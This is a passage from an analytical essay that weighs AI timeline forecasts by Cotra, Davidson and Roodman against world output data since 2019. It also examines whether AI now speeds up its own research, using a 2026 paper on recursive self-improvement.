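The outside reviewers were more varied. According to Karnofsky, machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's work on growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty reviewed his priors. Roodman's model had no such review, although much of its analysis appears in Davidson's growth report.

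The data behind the reports are independent even though the researchers are connected. For example, estimates of the brain's computing power don't depend on who compiled the estimates of world output in 1700. But colleagues can still overlook the same mistake, or lean the same way when they choose a number by judgement. Karnofsky agrees that the discussion is too "small, homogeneous and insular", but he doesn't think people should wait for a mature field of experts before acting on the arguments. The sensible response is to trust all the reports somewhat less. Dropping one wouldn't help, because any shared bias would remain in the others.

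### When agreement is reassuring

Davidson describes Cotra's probabilities as broadly consistent with expert surveys and with plausible priors, but they match his own priors only loosely. She gives a probability of 80 per cent by 2100 (odds of 4 to 1) and he gives 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4), so her odds are 16 times his.

Cotra's forecast agrees much more closely with the survey, and Karnofsky mentions this in his series summary to support the claim that AI able to automate science is more likely than not this century. How strongly the agreement supports her forecast depends on how likely the two would be to agree if both were wrong. Suppose the survey has an 80 per cent chance of matching her forecast if she is roughly right, and a 20 per cent chance of matching it by accident if she is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that she is roughly right by 4. If a shared bias raises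 the second chance to 60 per cent, the agreement multiplies those odds by only about 1.3.

Scott Alexander raises the possibility of such a bias in *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on Cotra's report. He first counts it in Cotra's favour that she arrived at about the same year as the survey and the forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. But he then considers "Platt's law", the joke that people always expect powerful AI in about thirty years. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that it would arrive by 2023, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2052. Alexander asks whether all these forecasters might be adjusting their numbers towards thirty years because it feels comfortably far away.

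His other examples fit the joke less well, since Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each predicted AI 22 years ahead. But Cotra's method leaves plenty of room for this kind of drift, because she had to choose the weights and the length of the tasks largely by judgement, and her range of plausible medians covers 50 years. Her central estimate falls near other people's, but this is therefore only weak confirmation.

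### Using the growth record once

Karnofsky has a good defence against the charge of double counting. He uses the growth record to argue against a sceptical prior, and then uses AI forecasts to raise the probability. Suppose a sceptic gives transformative AI a 1 per cent chance because growth has always seemed steady. After looking at the longer record, she decides this was a poor reason for such a low figure and moves to 20 per cent. A computing forecast with a likelihood ratio of 4 then takes her to 50 per cent. Because the growth record has already raised her starting probability, multiplying the odds by another factor of 2 for the same record would count it twice and take her to 67 per cent.

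Karnofsky's numbers are consistent with this defence. He calls Cotra's forecast the most informative available and says his own best guesses are similar. If he had added the growth record as further evidence for it, his probabilities should be higher than hers, but his figure for 2100 is lower. He thinks her method is more likely to give dates that are too late than too early, but he prefers to err on the conservative side, partly because of the burden of proof, and such considerations seem to have lowered his estimate.

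The defence fails when someone cites Roodman's date of 2047 as agreeing with Cotra's 2050, because that treats the growth curve as a second forecast of AI, although its only variable is output. Karnofsky comes close to doing this when he notes that Roodman's projection is near his own dates.

The match also depends on the date of the comparison and how the curve is fitted. Roodman's median shifts by decades with the data he uses, but that choice doesn't affect how much computation it takes to train an AI system. The curve predicted a wait of about thirty years in both 2000 and 2019, so it would have seemed to match any forecast made in either year that put AI about thirty years away.

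Cotra's date is also too imprecise to confirm the decade projected from a growth curve. Her method gives rough limits, as Karnofsky noted in the title of a later post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

Using the term "outside view" loosely makes this mistake easier. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the term now covers many methods besides the original one. His list of what people call an outside view includes extrapolating gross world product to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Cotra's model appears both on that list and on his list of what people call an inside view. So giving two methods different labels doesn't show that they use different evidence.

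Kokotajlo objects when people give respectable names to their intuitions, and when they combine several methods in an average whose weights they choose by feel. He does not reject growth trends or discuss double counting, but such an average can reintroduce the growth curve as a forecast of AI. For example, the equal-weight average of Davidson's 20 per cent and Cotra's 80 per cent for 2100 is 50 per cent. In Roodman's fitted model, an explosion by 2100 is almost certain, so including it as a third forecast at 100 per cent raises the average to 67 per cent without adding any information about whether researchers can build transformative AI.

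## The forecast against the record since 2020

Roodman's output series ends in 2019, so growth since then tests his curve on data he did not use to fit it. The same years test a separate claim, that AI could do the work of researchers and so restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. The two tests can give different results, because world output could grow slowly while AI became able to do research, or it could boom for reasons unrelated to AI.

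### World output and the curve

With an exponent of 0.552 and an explosion in 2047, the central equation makes output depend only on the time remaining. That time fell from 28 years in 2019 to 22 years in 2025, so output should have grown by a factor of:

(28/22)^(1/0.552) ≈ 1.55

By 2026 the factor is 1.68. This is again arithmetic without shocks, not a percentile from Roodman's full model.

World output fell by 2.7 per cent in 2020, rose by 6.7 per cent in 2021 and then grew by 3.3 to 3.8 per cent a year, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In October 2026 the IMF put growth at 3.5 per cent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 per cent for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Compounding these rates gives a rise from 2019 of 19 per cent by 2025 and 23 per cent by 2026.

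The table shows these figures alongside Roodman's four main fits. The fits start in either 10,000 BCE or a million years ago, and after 1950 they use either annual data or data at ten-year intervals.

| Path from 2019 | Rise by 2025 | Rise by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly data (explosion in 2047) | 55% | 68% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual data (2073) | 32% | 38% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly data (2041) | 66% | 84% |
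| From 1 million BCE, annual data (2060) | 36% | 44% |
| Steady growth at the 2000–2019 average of 3.65% | 24% | 29% |
| IMF figures, with a forecast for 2026 | 19% | 23% |

World output is well below every fitted curve, and by 2026 it is about 27 per cent below the 2047 curve. The IMF's main figures, like Roodman's source, convert currencies at purchasing power parity, which allows for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, output had risen only 16 per cent by 2025.

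The pandemic explains little of the gap. If output had grown in both 2020 and 2021 at 3.3 per cent, its average for 2008 to 2017, it would have risen by about 22 per cent by 2025. The pandemic therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 36 missing percentage points. The gap remains large when the pandemic years are left out. Between 2021 and 2026, the curve requires a rise of 47 per cent, while the IMF's figures show 18 per cent. War in the Middle East has slowed growth in 2026, but only from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent, and the curve requires almost 9 per cent that year.

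Roodman's model allows for bad luck of this kind, and one low observation would not refute it. But the four observations before this one, from 1990 to 2019, were also low.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on hyperbolic models of AI progress, gives a fair standard for judging such curves. A hyperbolic model succeeds if it predicts a good part of the real path much better than equally simple alternatives and explains why growth is so fast. Since 2019, the 2047 curve has missed by 36 percentage points, while a projection of steady growth at the earlier average has missed by 5. A defender could still say that the curve described the world well until the 1960s, but would then have to abandon it as a forecast.

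### The date keeps moving

Nobody appears to have published a refit of Roodman's model on data from after 2019, but the model's central equation gives a rough update. Growth from 2022 to 2026, including the forecast for 2026, averages about 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, with an exponent of 0.552, the explosion would come 54 years after 2026, in 2080. The same calculation with average growth from 2000 to 2019 gave 2069, so the projected date has moved 11 years later in the seven years since 2019.

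*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) imagines Charlemagne and Napoleon projecting a singularity from the data of their own times. Charlemagne would have expected one in about 300 years, and Napoleon in about 30. Both would have been wrong about the date, but the projected wait shrank from Charlemagne's time to Napoleon's, as it should when growth accelerates. It has hardly shrunk since, if Roodman's 2019 projection of 28 years is comparable.

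Von Foerster's equation predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. With the constants in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the equation gives about 200 billion people at the start of that year. The actual population was a little over 8 billion.

### What AI has added to output so far

AI already affects world growth, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts for several countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3 per cent, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

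The benefits are concentrated in a few places. In the October forecast, 32 countries account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. The United States gains less than its spending suggests, because it imports much of the equipment. When an American company buys a foreign-made server, the purchase adds to American investment, but statisticians subtract the import from American GDP and count the output in the GDP of the country that made it.

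This spending is weak evidence for the growth argument. Building a data centre adds to output, just as building an office block does even if it later stands empty. The feedback loop requires the systems inside the data centre to do work that once required people. The IMF's forecast assumes that the AI boom will moderate, and its chief economist named a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks. Both are consistent with an investment boom that might end.

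There is less sign of AI in productivity. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026 by the economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Spread evenly, the output gain would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while explosive growth would require an increase of about 27 points.

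Executives may be poor judges of this, and output figures leave out some of the benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to users is well above what AI companies earn. But Roodman's curve and Davidson's definition of explosive growth both concern measured output, so free benefits to users do not bring the record closer to the forecast.

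### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI may affect research long before it affects the wider economy, and AI companies are the obvious place to look for this effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI now improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are university economists.

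They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. For this to happen, better AI must help researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms must produce AI that helps even more. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

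In its simplest form, their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Researchers measure the efficiency of algorithms by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 over the next seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues base their main calculation on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

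The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many tests of AI systems. In past data, tripling the efficiency of algorithms added about seven points to the index, which corresponds to 6.5 in the formula. The product exceeds 1 only if the middle number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research about 15 per cent more productive. At that threshold, seven points would roughly triple research effort, which would produce the next threefold gain in efficiency.

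They then estimate what a point has been worth in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with a coding tool, scores 16 points below its later Claude Opus 4.8. At the time of the earlier release, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential trial found that it made experienced programmers less so. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is:

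4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9 per cent a point, well below 15. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a ninefold gain.

The 9 per cent is probably too high. It relies on what a company's own engineers say about its product, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the figure only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. In an analysis for Epoch AI, You (2025) estimated that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and faster programmers don't make those experiments cheaper.

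The 15 per cent figure is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for four of the estimates the paper cites, with growth in research inputs kept at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
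| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent, so a reader who also believed Anthropic's engineers would conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. No row of the table leads to that conclusion if the reader uses METR's survey instead. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows which measurements matter, but it can't rule out an acceleration and isn't presented as doing so.

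### Signs that the effect is growing

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each point is becoming worth more. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies reporting on themselves.

Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

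None of these figures measures how much faster research went. Lines of code are easy to produce, and Anthropic's engineers reported a productivity gain only half as large as the increase in lines. OpenAI's figure shows what it is willing to spend on AI assistance, which suggests that its managers find the help valuable, but a 100-fold increase is less significant if it started from almost nothing.

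Tests of AI research ability give mixed results. The companies' reports show AI systems generally beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run more efficiently, but often failing at complex debugging. This matters because research can stall on whatever AI does badly. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises the total only to 1.98. Progress would look like a takeoff at first, then level off as the total gain approached a factor of two.

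Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and consider them likely. Benjamin Jones raised the same difficulty about the whole economy, but here it appears in the industry where AI should be most useful.

### From AI research to economic growth

Even a real acceleration in AI research might not speed up the economy. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, clear answers, such as mathematics and making code run faster, without getting much better at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it might spread to other work, for instance if a system found algorithms that let AI learn new jobs from very few examples.

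The growth argument involves a wider loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output funds more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. Almost nobody has measured how strongly capability raises output, but the executives' forecast allows a rough illustration. Suppose a 16-point rise on the index produced the 0.8 per cent gain in output that they expect. Each point would then raise output by about 0.05 per cent. With the value of 6.5 for the effect of computing power on capability, the part of the loop that runs through training would have a strength of 0.0005 × 6.5, or about 0.003. It would need a strength of 1 to sustain an acceleration without the other loops.

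The loop is much stronger inside AI companies. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, and they can raise money from investors before they earn it. A company can therefore multiply its spending on chips while the economy grows by 3 per cent. But its suppliers need electricity, land and capital from the rest of the economy, so AI companies will eventually have to slow down unless the economy grows faster. Local opposition is already an obstacle in the United States, where developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

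### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The IMF does not expect an acceleration. In April 2026 it projected that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2031 and the advanced economies by 1.5 per cent. On the 2047 curve, world growth would be about 11 per cent a year by 2031. Like the projections Davidson examined in 2021, the IMF's figure is a central estimate and does not include a probability of explosive growth.

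Forecasts about AI itself are bolder. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He knows the technology well but has a large stake in it.

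These forecasts are compatible. AI could build its successor in 2028 while the economy still grew by about 3 per cent in 2031, if the new systems were good mainly at AI research or if companies took years to put them to use. Someone who expects explosive growth soon has to believe the delay between AI building its successor and faster economic growth will be short. Output statistics so far don't support that belief, but they probably wouldn't if AI has only recently become useful for research.

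### What the three authors have done since

Davidson has continued to work on the question, but with causal models. In April 2026 he and three economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, published a working paper on when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. The paper extends the standard theory to several kinds of technology that improve one another, and gives a general test for whether the combined feedback loops are strong enough to produce such growth. Cunningham's group, which includes Halperin, built its model on that work, and neither model requires output to have followed a hyperbola since antiquity.

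An earlier post by Davidson, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, helps explain the change of emphasis. He wrote that the growth models he finds most plausible "aren't surprised that growth hasn't increased since 1880", because more output no longer led to more people. The same reasoning applies to the years since 2019. AI had not replaced most workers, so on Davidson's account there was no reason to expect output to accelerate, and slow growth is evidence against Roodman's dates but not Davidson's.

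This makes Davidson's account harder to test. It explains slow growth before AI can replace workers and predicts fast growth afterwards, so output figures can contradict it only once such AI exists. Until then, the evidence has to come from measurements of what AI can do and how much it helps.

Karnofsky, who previously funded work on AI risk, had joined the AI company Anthropic by August 2025 and was helping to design its policy for managing the risks of advanced AI. That month he discussed the series on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025). The episode's listed topics include whether recent economic growth can last, why each researcher achieves less as a field matures, and whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research. These topics concern the causes of growth, and neither Roodman's curve nor its date is listed.

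Roodman's arXiv posting in 2026 left his 2020 text unchanged, so it doesn't show whether he still stands by the estimates.

### How much a few years can show

Fast progress in AI since 2020 makes Karnofsky's conclusion more believable, because it is direct evidence about whether researchers can build transformative AI. But it doesn't support Roodman's growth curve. Suppose AI automates research in the 2030s and growth passes 30 per cent in the early 2040s, close to Roodman's median date of 2047. The equation would still have been wrong about the path, since it required output to rise by 68 per cent by 2026. The match with 2047 would be a coincidence, because growth would have jumped as a result of an invention that the equation doesn't include.

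Slow growth since 2019 is strong evidence against the early dates, which required an immediate change, but much weaker evidence against later ones. If the central equation starts from the 2000–2019 growth rate instead of the faster rate needed for an explosion in 2047, it gives a rise of 26 per cent by 2025. Steady growth gives 24 per cent, and the actual figure without the pandemic would have been about 22. The two-point gap between the forecasts is too small to distinguish an economy heading for an explosion in 2069 from one that will never accelerate.

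Another decade of data may not show whether growth is accelerating as the equation predicts. Starting from growth of 3.4 per cent in 2026, the equation gives about 4.1 per cent in 2036. Output would then be only 4 per cent larger than under steady growth, a difference that one recession could hide. By the 2050s the two paths would be easy to tell apart, because the equation gives growth of more than 6 per cent a year.
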